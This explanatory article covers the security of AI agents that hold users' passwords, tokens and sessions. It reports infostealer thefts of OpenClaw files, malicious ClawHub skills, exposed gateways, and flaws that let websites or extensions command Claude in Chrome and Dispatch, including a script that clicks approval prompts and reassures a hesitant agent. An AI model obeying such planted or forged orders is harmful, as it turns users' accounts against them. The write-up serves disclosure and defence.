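# Security of AI agents that hold a user's passwords, read sign-in codes and act on accounts

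## How an agent comes to hold passwords, mail and open accounts

An AI agent is a large language model, a program trained to produce text, that runs in a loop with tools so it can read, decide and act over many steps. Some agents work on a person's own computer or in their browser. They read the person's mail, sign in to shops, booking sites and employers' systems, and act there in the person's name. Such agents reached consumers quickly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, and a month later the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of the agent that became OpenClaw.

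An agent that acts on a user's accounts needs the passwords, sign-in codes and open sessions that are meant to give only the user access. Many of its security problems arise because it uses them while reading web pages and messages that anyone may have written.

### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) adopt his definition in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* and trace a single request through an OpenClaw-type agent. In their example, a user wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

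The message arrives at the gateway, an always-running process that checks whether the sender may talk to the agent. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, then writes a long opening text. This text contains the agent's name and manner, what the agent remembers about the user (here, the user's location), descriptions of the available tools, and the recent conversation. A tool is a program with fixed inputs that does something like send an email, run a command or query a weather service. The runtime puts the opening text and the user's request at the start of a message list and passes the whole list to the model.

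The model returns its next step. If that step is a tool call, the runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the list and passes the list back to the model. So the runtime adds the forecast to the list, the model returns a call to write a file, and the runtime writes it. This loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit. The gateway then delivers the answer.

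Everything the agent works with goes into that list as text, including the user's instruction, emails, web pages and any password the user typed into the chat. The model can tell these apart only by their wording and formatting marks. Pirch and colleagues examined four agents of this type and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted material in one shared list. Security rules in the opening text also reach the model as text, and later text can override them. The list also holds intermediate results that never appear in the chat window, so it can contain a secret without the user noticing.

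The loop can start without a person present, because timers and automatic notices from other services can trigger it just as a message can. OpenClaw also keeps a long-term memory of preferences and past exchanges (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*), so what the agent read in one session can affect what it does in another.

### The main products and where they run

OpenClaw is free, open-source software that runs on the user's own machine. It was called Clawdbot until January 27, 2026, when Steinberger renamed it Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He renamed it OpenClaw three days later. The user chooses which company's model to connect, then messages the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram, Signal or another chat app, as they would a person. Sims reported in *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital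 life* that users give it access to their files, apps and login credentials, and that some had given it credit card details so that it could shop.

It is hard to say how many people do this. By August 26, 2026, OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). A star is a bookmark and a fork is a copy of the code, so neither counts users. When OpenClaw announced its non-profit foundation, it claimed 4.5 million "new claws" a week but did not define a claw. A weekly figure that large seems more likely to count downloads than people. The security company Token provides a somewhat better indication of real use. According to Sims, it found that a fifth of its clients had OpenClaw running somewhere, possibly without their IT departments' knowledge, but a security company's clients are hardly a random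 sample.

The project is active. Version 2.0 came out on August 30. In October, Mint's *OpenClaw creator turns to X after app review delay* (2026) described an Android app that connects a phone to a gateway running elsewhere. Steinberger has worked at OpenAI since February, and OpenAI is a major donor to the foundation.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork carries out office tasks from the Claude desktop app on macOS and Windows, and it can control other programs on the machine. This feature, called computer use, is in beta on the individual Pro, Max and Ultra plans and unavailable to Team and Enterprise customers, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Anthropic also sells Claude in Chrome, an extension for Google's browser that began as a pilot in 2025. It became available on every paid plan in 2026, though not yet on phones or in other browsers built on the same engine,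 according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Neither document gives user numbers.

Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, is a complete browser that runs on the user's computer and has a built-in agent. It was still on the market in August 2026, when researchers from the security firm Zenity demonstrated attacks on it and four rivals at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas.

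Atlas was OpenAI's equivalent. It launched on October 21, 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). It was only ever released for macOS, where paying users could try an "agent mode" that OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* said could help with "planning events or booking appointments while you browse". MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026) reported the retirement in July, and OpenAI announced in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that the browser would stop working on August 9, 2026. According to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026), James Sun of OpenAI explained that persuading people to change browsers had proved much harder than adding the functions to the browser they already had.

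The functions therefore remained available after the product ended. ChatGPT now has a browser built into its desktop app, an extension for Chrome, and a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer at OpenAI and keeps working after the user closes their laptop. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI added sign-in to the cloud browser on August 25. OpenAI had ruled this out in its documentation until shortly before then.

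### Three routes to an account

A connector is a link to one service, such as Gmail or Slack, through that service's programming interface. The user approves the link once, usually on a consent page, and the service issues an access token that the agent's software attaches to each request. The token has stated limits, but they can be wide. According to MacRumors, the iCloud Mail connection that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in October 2026 lets ChatGPT search and read mail, manage messages and drafts, look up contacts and send email.

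A user can give an agent access to accounts without visibly handing anything over, by letting it work in a browser that is already signed in. The browser stores proof of each earlier sign-in and attaches it to every page request, whether a person or an agent caused the click. Claude in Chrome works through the user's existing logins. ChatGPT's Chrome extension does too, but the browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its own separate state, as OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains. An agent in a separate browser can reach only the accounts that someone has signed in to there, whereas an agent in the user's everyday browser can immediately reach every account the user has not signed out of.

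Computer use is the most general route, because the agent can operate any program that a person could. It receives screenshots of the desktop and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* asks Mac users to grant the Screen Recording permission, which lets software capture the display, and the Accessibility permission, which lets it operate other applications. Anything visible in a screenshot becomes input to the model, including a bank balance in a neighbouring window or a sign-in code in a notification.

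Cowork asks the user for permission before it uses each application, but Anthropic acknowledges that an action in one application can still affect another. If Claude clicks a link in a mail program, the page can open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude permission to use Chrome. Claude cannot see the Chrome window, but the page still loads. Anthropic advises users not to use the computer use feature with banking, healthcare or government apps.

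The user may not be the one who chooses among these routes. Cowork tries a connector first, because connectors are faster and make fewer mistakes, then a browser, and uses the screen if neither works. ChatGPT also chooses between a connected app and its cloud browser. Even if a user has declined to connect a service, the agent can still reach the account through a browser that is signed in to it.

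### What each credential allows

A credential is anything that proves identity to a service. Agents encounter five common kinds, which differ considerably in what they let a holder do.

Anyone who has a password can start new sessions from any device and often change the account's settings, including the password. If the account has a second sign-in step, they need to complete that too. An access token lets software act on the account within stated limits, without needing the password or repeating the second step. The keys OpenClaw uses to pay for a model are similar, and anyone who has one can run up charges on the owner's account.

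A session cookie is the browser's stored proof that the user has already signed in. Someone who copies it to another machine can often continue the session without the password or sign-in code, although some services tie the cookie to a device or ask for the password again before a sensitive change. When OpenAI wound down Atlas, it told workplace administrators to have their users treat exported cookie and session files as sensitive data.

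A one-time code, sent by email or SMS or generated by an app, is valid for a single sign-in. It usually works only together with a password, but some services require only an emailed code. A sign-in link, also called a magic link, signs in whoever opens it.

Lifetimes and methods of cancelling vary by service. The usual pattern is as follows.

| Credential | How long it usually lasts | How the user ends it |
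|---|---|---|
| Password | Until someone changes it | Change it at the service |
| Access token | Often about an hour, but a companion "refresh token" can renew it for months | Remove the app from the account's list of connected apps |
| Session cookie | Hours to weeks, sometimes longer | Sign out, or use "sign out of all devices" |
| One-time code | About 30 seconds from an app, several minutes by email or SMS | Use it or let it expire |
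| Sign-in link | Minutes to a day | Use it or let it expire |

If a user suspects that something has gone wrong with an agent, changing the password may not be enough. Many services leave access tokens valid after a password change, and some also leave other sessions open. Deleting a cookie removes only that browser's copy. A thorough clean-up means reviewing the lists of connected apps and active sessions at every service the agent has used.

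### Changing a booking

Suppose a user has an agent with a mail connector and a browser, and wants to arrive at a hotel a day late. The example involves no attack and no mistake by the agent.

1. Some weeks earlier, the user connected the agent to a mailbox and the mail service issued an access token. Since then the agent has been able to search and read every message there, whoever sent it.
2. The user writes: "Move my hotel booking from Friday to Saturday." This gives the agent authority over one booking. The limit exists only in the sentence, and none of the credentials that follow contains it.
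3. The agent opens the hotel's website and reaches the sign-in page. If the browser still holds a session from the user's last visit, the agent is inside the account at once and the next three steps fall away.
4. The agent enters the user name and the password, which the user has typed into the chat or left in a file. The password has now passed to the agent. Since the model has read it in order to type it, the password is also in the message list, and with a hosted model it has travelled to the company that runs the model.
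5. The hotel emails a six-digit code. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the message and reads the code, which is the second secret to change hands. The same search may bring up messages from other senders.
6. The agent enters the code, and the site sets a session cookie. The agent now has the open account, with every booking, the home address and any saved card.
7. It picks Saturday and submits the change. At this point it exercises the user's authority to make a contract and spend money, because the hotel treats the request as the customer's own and may charge the difference to the saved card.
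8. The agent reports back. The code has expired. The mailbox token and the session cookie remain valid, and so does the password.

The user asked for one changed date, and the agent ended up with a mailbox and a customer account.

Products differ in how many of these steps they leave to the model. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that pauses at the sign-in page while the user fills in a separate form. The user name and password go straight to the remote browser, where the model cannot see them, and the user may have to supply the security code too. ChatGPT is also designed to ask the user before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. These measures change steps 4, 5 and 7 but not step 6. The session stays on a computer at OpenAI, available for future tasks, until it expires or the user clears it.

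### Strangers' text and the user's authority

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. The attacker needs only a way to put text where the agent will read it, not a password or access to the user's computer.

In the hotel example, the agent read at least two things the user did not write, the hotel's web page and the results of a mailbox search, and it read the page with a session open. If either had contained an instruction that the model mistook for the user's, the agent could have acted on it using all the access it had by then. SC Media (2026), reporting on the Zenity demonstrations, says the AI can do anything online that its user can, under the user's name.

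The hotel would struggle to notice, because it receives a valid cookie and a well-formed request, just as it would if the customer had clicked the button. A service that issues an access token can identify the app it issued the token to and restrict what that app may do. Some websites also detect and block automated browsers, which OpenAI lists as one reason a cloud browser task may fail. But even a hotel that detects an agent cannot tell from the request whether the new date came from its customer or from text in somebody else's email.

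## Passwords and tokens stored on the agent's computer

An agent on its owner's machine has to run at night and restart after a power cut with nobody there to type a password, so it keeps its secrets where it can read them without help. OpenClaw keeps most of them in one folder in the user's home directory. It warns owners to assume that anything in that folder may contain secrets or private data.

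### What OpenClaw writes to disk

The table combines OpenClaw's own map of its storage with the files that the security company Hudson Rock examined after a theft.

| Item | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Key for the language model | Use the model at the owner's expense |
| WhatsApp session file | Read and send messages from the linked WhatsApp account |
| Telegram, Discord and Slack tokens | Read and write in those apps as the agent |
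| Sign-in sessions for other connected tools | Use those services within each token's limits |
| Gateway token | Give the agent orders, if the thief can reach the gateway |
| Device key pair | Sign messages so that they seem to come from the owner's device |
| Conversation logs and memory files | Learn what the owner does, with whom and when |

This list includes no separate storage location for ordinary website passwords, but if the owner has typed one into the chat, a copy may stay in the log. The sandboxes in which OpenClaw can run tools also accumulate copies of files that the agent has read or written there.

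According to OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach*, early versions of OpenClaw stored credentials in plain text, including API keys, the long strings that services issue to software in place of passwords. Any program that could open the files could read them. Credentials that the user had deleted could survive in backup files. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rated plain-text storage a critical threat in its analysis of OpenClaw.

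Encrypting the files would give limited protection, because an unattended program also needs the decryption key. If the key is stored on the same machine, whoever copies the files can often copy the key too.

OpenClaw's *Secrets management* (2026), in a version from February 26, describes "secret references", which let the configuration file hold a pointer to a password or token instead of the value itself. OpenClaw fetches the value at start-up from an environment variable (a setting that the operating system passes to a program), a separate file or a password manager, then keeps it in the program's memory.

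OpenClaw's references are optional, and it still accepts credentials in plain text. By design, they don't cover the refresh tokens that renew an agent's access to connected accounts, or other credentials that change while the program runs. OpenClaw advises owners to protect these by isolating the agent or keeping them in a separate credential proxy. Old backups and copied configuration files remain dangerous until the owner deletes or moves them, because the agent can use its ordinary tools to read any plain-text key in a file it can access, even if OpenClaw hides the same key elsewhere.

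The storage format for the model keys has also changed. In February OpenClaw listed a text file, but the later storage map lists an SQLite database. SQLite does not encrypt its contents by default, so the change alone would not stop a thief who copies the whole folder from reading the keys.

### Theft by ordinary malware

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, cookies and files from an infected computer and sends them to its operator. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, which tracks such infections, reported that an infostealer had taken a victim's OpenClaw configuration. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf infostealer active since 2018.

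The malware searched the disk for file types and folder names often associated with secrets, and found the agent's folder that way. It had no component written for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock calls the capture inadvertent, but gives OpenClaw's folder as an example of the names the malware searched for. If that is right, someone had already added the name to the search list. Either way, the operator did not need to know how agents work.

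The thief obtained the gateway token, the device's private key, and the agent's memory and standing instruction files. Hudson Rock predicts that criminals will build dedicated modules for these files, as they have for Chrome and Telegram.

This is solid evidence that the theft happens, but it concerns one machine. Hudson Rock does not report that anyone used the stolen files, and its warnings about what a thief could do depend on other conditions. For example, the gateway token allows remote control only if the gateway accepts outside connections, a separate weakness that the next section covers. Hudson Rock's own AI system produced part of the risk assessment by analysing the files and working out how an attacker might combine them.

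### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A skill is an add-on package of instructions and code that gives an agent a new ability. OpenClaw users find and publish skills on a marketplace called ClawHub. Koi (2026), a software security company, examined all 2,857 skills there at the start of February and classed 341 (about 12%) as malicious. Its researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help with the work and checked every finding himself.

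Koi attributed 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills were disguised as cryptocurrency tools, YouTube utilities, Google Workspace connections and, in 29 cases, ClawHub's own software under a slightly misspelt name. Their documentation listed another program to install first, and that program was the malware. On a Mac it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals keychain passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Telegram sessions and documents. On Windows it was a trojan that also recorded keystrokes.

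For most victims, then, a malicious skill was a new way to deliver a familiar kind of malware. A person who followed the installation instructions ran the malware outside the agent, so the attacker did not have to deceive a model. An agent with permission to run commands could perhaps follow the same instructions by itself, but Koi did not test that.

The other six skills were more varied. Three offered traders a fake sign-in tool. Two worked as advertised but contained a backdoor that opened during normal use and gave the attacker control of the machine. One posed as a weather tool, read the file where the agent kept its keys, and sent the contents away.

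*OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem*, from the identity company Auth0, describes the agent's plain-text key file as the campaign's main target. But in Koi's audit, only the weather tool targeted that file directly, although a general infostealer may well collect it too.

By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, more than double its earlier count. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills by then, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. Auth0 puts the share at roughly 20%, which does not fit Koi's figures. Neither company reports how many computers were infected, and the number of malicious skills is a poor guide to that because some skills are installed far more often than others.

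Skills can leak credentials even if they aren't malicious. According to Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026), the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found that 283 exposed keys, tokens or passwords in the text the model reads, which may also reveal them to the model's provider.

### What one stolen folder is worth

A thief who gets into an agent's folder can enter many accounts, rather than the one that a stolen shop password would open. OX Security reports that users give OpenClaw keys for their accounts with the payment company Stripe, the code-hosting site GitHub, and the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Whoever holds such a key can spend money or change software without using the sign-in page, where a second step might stop someone who has only a password.

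The second factor gives little protection here, because an access token or an already open chat session works without it. *How the Clawdbot/Moltbot AI Assistant Becomes a Backdoor for System Takeover* (Vikkii and Somalkar, 2026) reports tests confirming that an attacker could take WhatsApp session credentials and use them for surveillance. The attacker would not need the owner's phone or a new code.

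Unlike a password, the logs and memory files can show which bank the owner uses, who normally sends them invoices, when they travel and how they word a request. A fraudster could use these details to choose the most valuable account or to write a convincing message to one of the owner's colleagues. In Hudson Rock's case, the agent's standing instructions were to be "bold with internal actions" such as reading and organising. The company inferred from this that the memory files probably held private messages and calendar entries, but it did not publish the files' contents.

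Infostealers already take every password and cookie saved in a browser, which can give a thief access to many accounts. The agent's folder adds the chat sessions, the written record and service keys that the browser may never have held. The folder's value depends on what the owner has stored in it. A model key and a token that can only read one calendar are worth far less than the password to a main mailbox.

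### The Moltbook leak

An owner who protects the folder well can still lose a key that another company holds. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment, issued a key to each agent that joined. Its founder said publicly that he had written none of its code and had left that to AI.

On January 31, 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined Moltbook and found within minutes that anyone on the internet could read and change its database, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*. The database held 1.5 million agent keys, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. About 17,000 people owned the agents.

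Each key gave full control of an agent's Moltbook account, but not access to the owner's mailbox or computer. Fortune's (2026) phrase "API keys for 1.5 million agents" makes that limit easy to miss. The private conversations could also put accounts outside Moltbook at risk, because in some of them agents had sent each other OpenAI keys in plain text. Wiz does not say how many there were.

Moltbook repaired the database in stages, finishing a little over three hours after Wiz's first message. Strangers could still edit posts for more than an hour after the site blocked access to the agent keys. Agents read those posts, so an attacker could have planted instructions in them. Wiz showed that editing was possible by altering a post. It does not report that anyone else did so, but it could not vouch for the site's content from before the repair. Jamieson O'Reilly, who soon afterwards became OpenClaw's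 lead security adviser, had found the same fault independently.

Encrypting the agent's folder would not have helped the owners. They could only cancel the keys afterwards, if they knew which ones their agents had shared.

### What users and developers report

It is hard to tell from individual cases how large a part credentials play in OpenClaw's security problems. For *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied public complaints, gathering more than 25,000 posts written between January and July 2026 on 13 Reddit forums. They had two language models pick out the posts about security, and both models selected the same 1,218. Two people then reviewed each of these, with a third settling disagreements, and kept 162. A similar review of 358 reports with a security label in OpenClaw's GitHub repository left 180.

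The researchers then labelled each report with the weaknesses it described, using a standard catalogue of software faults. They could give one report several labels, and assigned 521 in all.

| Category | Typical problem | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Open interfaces, overly broad permissions | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure | Chats, keys or files visible to the wrong party | 96 | 18.4% |
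| Injection | Outside text or input that changes what the agent does | 87 | 16.7% |
| Execution | Unsafe skills and other add-ons | 61 | 11.7% |
| Secrets | Poorly protected credentials | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | Services reachable from outside | 22 | 4.2% |
| Resources | Runaway loops and costs | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | Missing logs, alerts or approvals | 18 | 3.5% |

Counting only the Secrets category, credentials account for 6.7% of the labels. That is probably too low, because Exposure also includes leaked keys. The two categories together make up a quarter of the labels, but Exposure also covers chats and workspace files, so the true share should lie between the two figures. Of 543 suggestions that the researchers extracted from Reddit comments, 10% were about managing credentials. Another 27% were about restricting access, and some of those also involved credentials, such as giving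 the agent a GitHub token that can only propose changes.

An agent can leak secrets even when no one is trying to steal them. In one case from a Reddit report, which the researchers reconstructed with dummy secrets, a user asks the agent to find a fault in a software project. The agent reads the configuration files, including the keys in them, and may repeat those keys in its answer.

These percentages describe what people chose to report. Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that each weakness was exploitable, and they warn that public forums over-represent visible failures. Their total is also a minimum. They checked 200 of the posts that both models had rejected and found none that belonged in the study, but a sample of that size cannot rule out an error rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, the roughly 24,000 rejected posts would include about 350 missed reports, twice as many as the study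 kept.

### Scanning, keychains and new keys

OpenClaw responded to the malicious skills by announcing on February 7, 2026, that the malware-checking service VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub, according to Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*. The system computes a digital fingerprint of each package and looks for a previous result. If there is none, a language model reads the instructions and code and describes what they do. ClawHub approves packages that the model classifies as harmless, attaches a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It repeats the check every day.

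Fingerprints alone would have been a weak defence against ClawHavoc, because the skill contained only directions to the malware, which was a separate download. The language model has a better chance of detecting such a skill, since its scan covers those directions. OpenClaw acknowledges that a skill can use plain language to steer an agent into harm without triggering a virus signature, and that a clean scan does not make a skill safe. Users can still download skills marked suspicious.

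The announcement gives no detection rate. Koi's higher count nine days later does not show whether the scanning worked, because Koi did not separate new skills from those published before scanning began. VPN Central's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* reports VirusTotal's early finding that "hundreds" of the more than 3,016 skills it had analysed had malicious characteristics, a label that covered everything from insecure coding to clear malice.

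Safer storage protects against only some kinds of theft. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* recommends encrypting the whole disk, which protects the data if someone steals the computer while it is switched off. Encryption doesn't stop malware on a running computer, because the disk is already unlocked. OpenClaw also provides an audit command that tightens file permissions and makes logs hide sensitive details again. The tighter permissions keep out other users of the computer, but usually not malware that the owner has started, because it runs with the owner's rights.

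An operating-system keychain is an encrypted store that releases a secret only to approved programs or after the user unlocks it. Because the secret is no longer in a readable file, a simple search of the disk or a forgotten backup won't expose it. But Atomic Stealer takes keychain passwords too. OpenClaw queries some password managers by running a command, and an agent with broad permission to run commands may be able to run the same one and read the answer.

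Rotation means replacing a key with a new one and cancelling the old. Auth0 warns that backup files can keep even rotated keys available, but those copies work only if the service never cancelled the old key. Knowing when to rotate is harder, because an infostealer takes keys without alerting the owner. Before replacing the keys for every connected service, the owner has to remove the malware, or it will collect the new keys too. Rotation also does nothing to protect the information in a stolen conversation log.

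Auth0 argues that all of this misses the main fault, which is that every skill can read the same set of keys. It proposes giving each skill a short-lived token for one service and purpose, so that a malicious calendar skill could not take the GitHub key. The argument is sound for skills, and credential brokers, covered in a later section, follow the same idea. However, Auth0 sells such a product, and its tool for OpenClaw keeps its own credentials in the operating system's keychain. A skill that only reads files would not find them there, but one that gets the owner to install Atomic Stealer might.

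## Who else can give the agent orders

Someone who can give an agent orders doesn't need to steal its credentials, because the agent already holds them and uses them on request. They also don't need to find out which accounts the credentials open, as a thief would.

An agent therefore needs a way to verify that an order comes from its owner. The ordinary software around the model usually does this before the model reads anything. It may check which chat account sent a message, whether a connection began on the same computer, or which website a request came from. If this check fails, a stranger's order reaches the model through the channel reserved for the user. Even a model that never mistook a stranger's text for the user's, as happens in a prompt injection, would have little basis for refusing the order.

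### OpenClaw gateways open to the internet

When OpenClaw became popular in January 2026, its gateway accepted any connection from the same computer without a password. Every computer uses the address 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, for itself. A machine elsewhere cannot normally connect from that address, so anyone who did was presumably at the keyboard or already running a program on the computer.

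This reasoning fails if the owner puts a reverse proxy in front of the gateway. A reverse proxy is a program that accepts connections from the internet and passes them to another program. An owner might install one to reach the agent from a phone. The proxy makes its own connection to the gateway, so if both run on the same computer, every request seems to come from 127.0.0.1, wherever it started. The gateway then gives a stranger the same access as the owner, unless the proxy passes on the visitor's real address and the gateway uses it. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* identifies this as the main reason that hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the public.

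In late January 2026, a researcher who uses the name @fmdz387 searched Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, and found nearly a thousand OpenClaw installations that anyone could use without signing in. That was early in OpenClaw's growth, so the figure is a poor guide to how many are exposed now. The search also didn't measure how many installations had been broken into.

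According to Kaspersky, Jamieson O'Reilly, who independently found the Moltbook fault, used such access to obtain Anthropic keys, Telegram bot tokens, Slack accounts and months of chat history. He could also send messages as the user and run commands with full administrator rights. Infostealers collect many of the same secrets, but O'Reilly got them without infecting a computer.

The basic fix is to require a password or token for every connection to the gateway, including local ones. An owner who needs a proxy should also set it to report where each request came from. Keeping the gateway off the public internet and reaching it through a private network is safer still. Kaspersky recommends running OpenClaw on a spare or rented computer, isolating that computer from the rest of the network, opening only the ports the owner has approved, and regularly running OpenClaw's own security audit.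 A token doesn't protect the gateway once someone has stolen it, as in the case Hudson Rock reported.

### Web pages that reach a local agent

A gateway that is closed to the internet can still be open to the owner's browser. The browser runs on the same computer as the agent, and a script in a web page can use it to request a connection to a program on that computer. The connection then comes from 127.0.0.1, so a firewall that filters incoming traffic won't block it.

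Browsers stop a page from reading most data that belongs to other sites. But they have traditionally let any page open a WebSocket, a two-way connection that stays open, and left the program at the other end to check which site the request came from. If that program runs on the user's computer and trusts every connection from that computer, the page can give it orders.

Wang and colleagues cite the company Oasis Security, which found that a malicious web page could take over an OpenClaw agent on the visitor's computer during ordinary browsing. The attack needed no browser plug-in or explicit action by the user.

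OpenClaw was not the first AI tool with this kind of weakness. Datadog Security Labs describes one in the extension that links Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a code editor. Anthropic fixed it in June 2025 with version 1.0.24. Another flaw, in Anthropic's tool for testing connectors, let an attacker run code on a developer's computer through the browser. Its severity was rated 9.4 out of 10.

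Two checks protect a local program against hostile pages. The browser attaches the requesting site's address, which the page cannot change, so the program can refuse any site it does not know. The program can also require a secret that the page does not have. The secret has to be long, or the program has to limit wrong guesses from local connections as strictly as from remote ones.

### A website that could command Claude in Chrome

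Claude in Chrome accepts messages from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, although it has no gateway like OpenClaw's. One kind of message was meant to let the site start a demonstration for new users. The extension passed the text in that message to Claude as the user's request.

Koi's *ShadowPrompt* explains how any website could use this channel. The extension accepted messages from every address ending in claude.ai. One of those addresses hosted a CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from bots) made by Arkose Labs. An old version of the CAPTCHA was still online, and a fault in it let other websites run their own code at that address. An attacker's page could load the old CAPTCHA invisibly and send Claude an order through it.

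The victim only had to have the extension and visit the attacker's page, without clicking anything or approving a request. According to Koi, the extension had more than three million users. In Koi's demonstration, the page obtained a lasting access token for the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts. Koi says an attacker could also have sent email as the victim and exported their conversations with Claude.

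Koi reported the flaw on December 26, 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On January 15, 2026, Anthropic released a version that accepted messages only from claude.ai itself. Arkose Labs fixed the CAPTCHA on February 19, which also protected people with older versions of the extension. The Cloud Security Alliance concludes that an agent's trust boundary covers every site its code trusts, including other companies' components on the vendor's own addresses.

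### Other extensions that pose as the user

The January repair stopped other websites from giving the agent orders, but not other extensions. Many browser extensions can run scripts inside the pages a user visits. If one runs a script on claude.ai, the script's messages come from the right address even though Anthropic did not write them.

The browser security company LayerX reported this problem, known as ClaudeBleed, on April 27, 2026. Its test extension declared no special permissions. The extension used Claude to share a Google Drive file with an outsider, copy code from a private GitHub repository and send email. It also had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message.

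Anthropic replied that it already knew of the problem and would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. According to LayerX, the version released on May 6 kept that part and added approval requests, which LayerX could still bypass. Anthropic also limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, so they could no longer send Claude their own text.

The company Manifold Security then found that another extension could start those tasks with a forged click. Claude in Chrome watches for a click on a particular button on claude.ai, but did not check whether a person or a script had clicked. The Hacker News (2026) examined the version current in July and confirmed the fault. Three of the nine tasks were practice exercises, and three used DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow. The other three opened the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

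The attacker first needed an extension that could run a script on claude.ai. By default, Claude asked for approval before it read anything, but if the user had chosen "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with the default setting and 9.6 with "Act without asking".

The higher score may overstate the harm, because the attacker could choose a task but not write one. Punto Informatico's *Claude per Chrome consente di eseguire azioni pericolose* describes the Gmail task as unsubscribing from promotional mail. Claude has to read the inbox to do this, but the task doesn't send the contents to anyone, and The Hacker News does not describe a way for the attacker to collect them. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* warns that a rogue extension could make Claude send emails. LayerX had shown this before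 the restriction, but the nine tasks do not seem to allow it.

Manifold reported the forged click on May 21, along with a second weakness that could let Claude's side panel start without permission checks. Anthropic closed both reports. It said the ClaudeBleed report already covered the first and "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the second as informative because only the extension could start the panel that way. The Hacker News found both weaknesses still present on July 14, eight releases after the report. Version 1.0.81 followed on July 16, but Punto Informatico could not establish whether it fixed the forged click.

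### From a browser extension to the desktop

Dispatch lets people send tasks from their phone to Claude Desktop, an app that can work with files and run commands on their computer. On November 4, 2026, Gal Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that Dispatch also accepted orders from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the site showed no link to Dispatch. Weizman works for Forever Security, which sells protection for computers and browsers.

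The attacker again needed an extension that could run scripts on claude.ai. The user had to be signed in to both the website and the desktop app, with Dispatch turned on, the app open and the computer awake. In the test, a script sent Claude four messages asking it to install a software package. Claude hesitated because it did not recognise the package, and a follow-up message written as if by the user reassured it. The approval requests appeared on the web page, where the script clicked "Allow".

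The package opened the Calculator app, a standard, harmless way to show that an attacker can run code. An attacker could have used the same step to copy files or install a backdoor, within the limits of Claude's permissions on the computer. Deception played a part, since Claude might not have continued without the reassurance, but it worked because Claude received the message as if the user had sent it.

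Weizman says the browser and the desktop app could be on different computers if both were signed in to the same Claude account. An extension on someone's home computer might then run commands on their work laptop. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) points out that the researchers tested the attack on one computer, not across two. They do report seeing personal Claude accounts with cross-device Dispatch turned on at their customers' workplaces.

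Forever Security reported the flaw on May 14. Anthropic accepted the report as valid five days later, then closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally. On October 13 it told the researchers it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November the researchers said the attack still worked. Anthropic wrote on its help page that Dispatch was closed to new users but that some existing users could "keep using it for now".

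Lyons, in *Anthropic won't fix a Claude Dispatch flaw*, writes that Anthropic has taken no action to fix the flaw. Turning away new users limits how many people are exposed but does not protect existing users. Retiring Dispatch may not end the problem, because Weizman says that Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, which also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer, allow the same attack. He has not published a test of either.

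### Whether a malicious extension is already a compromise

Software companies often respond to findings like these by saying that a computer with a malicious extension or local program is already compromised, so what the attacker does next is not a fault in their product. Anthropic did not give that reason in the replies the researchers describe, and mostly said that it already knew about the problem. But the argument affects how urgently a company should fix the problem. Weizman accepts part of it, calling an extension that can read sensitive pages and act through open sessions "already a serious compromise".

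The argument is strong for malware running with the owner's rights. Such a program can read OpenClaw's folder and take the gateway token, so a stricter gateway would hardly slow it down. The argument is also reasonable for an extension that the user has allowed to read and change every website, because that extension can read an open Gmail page without using Claude.

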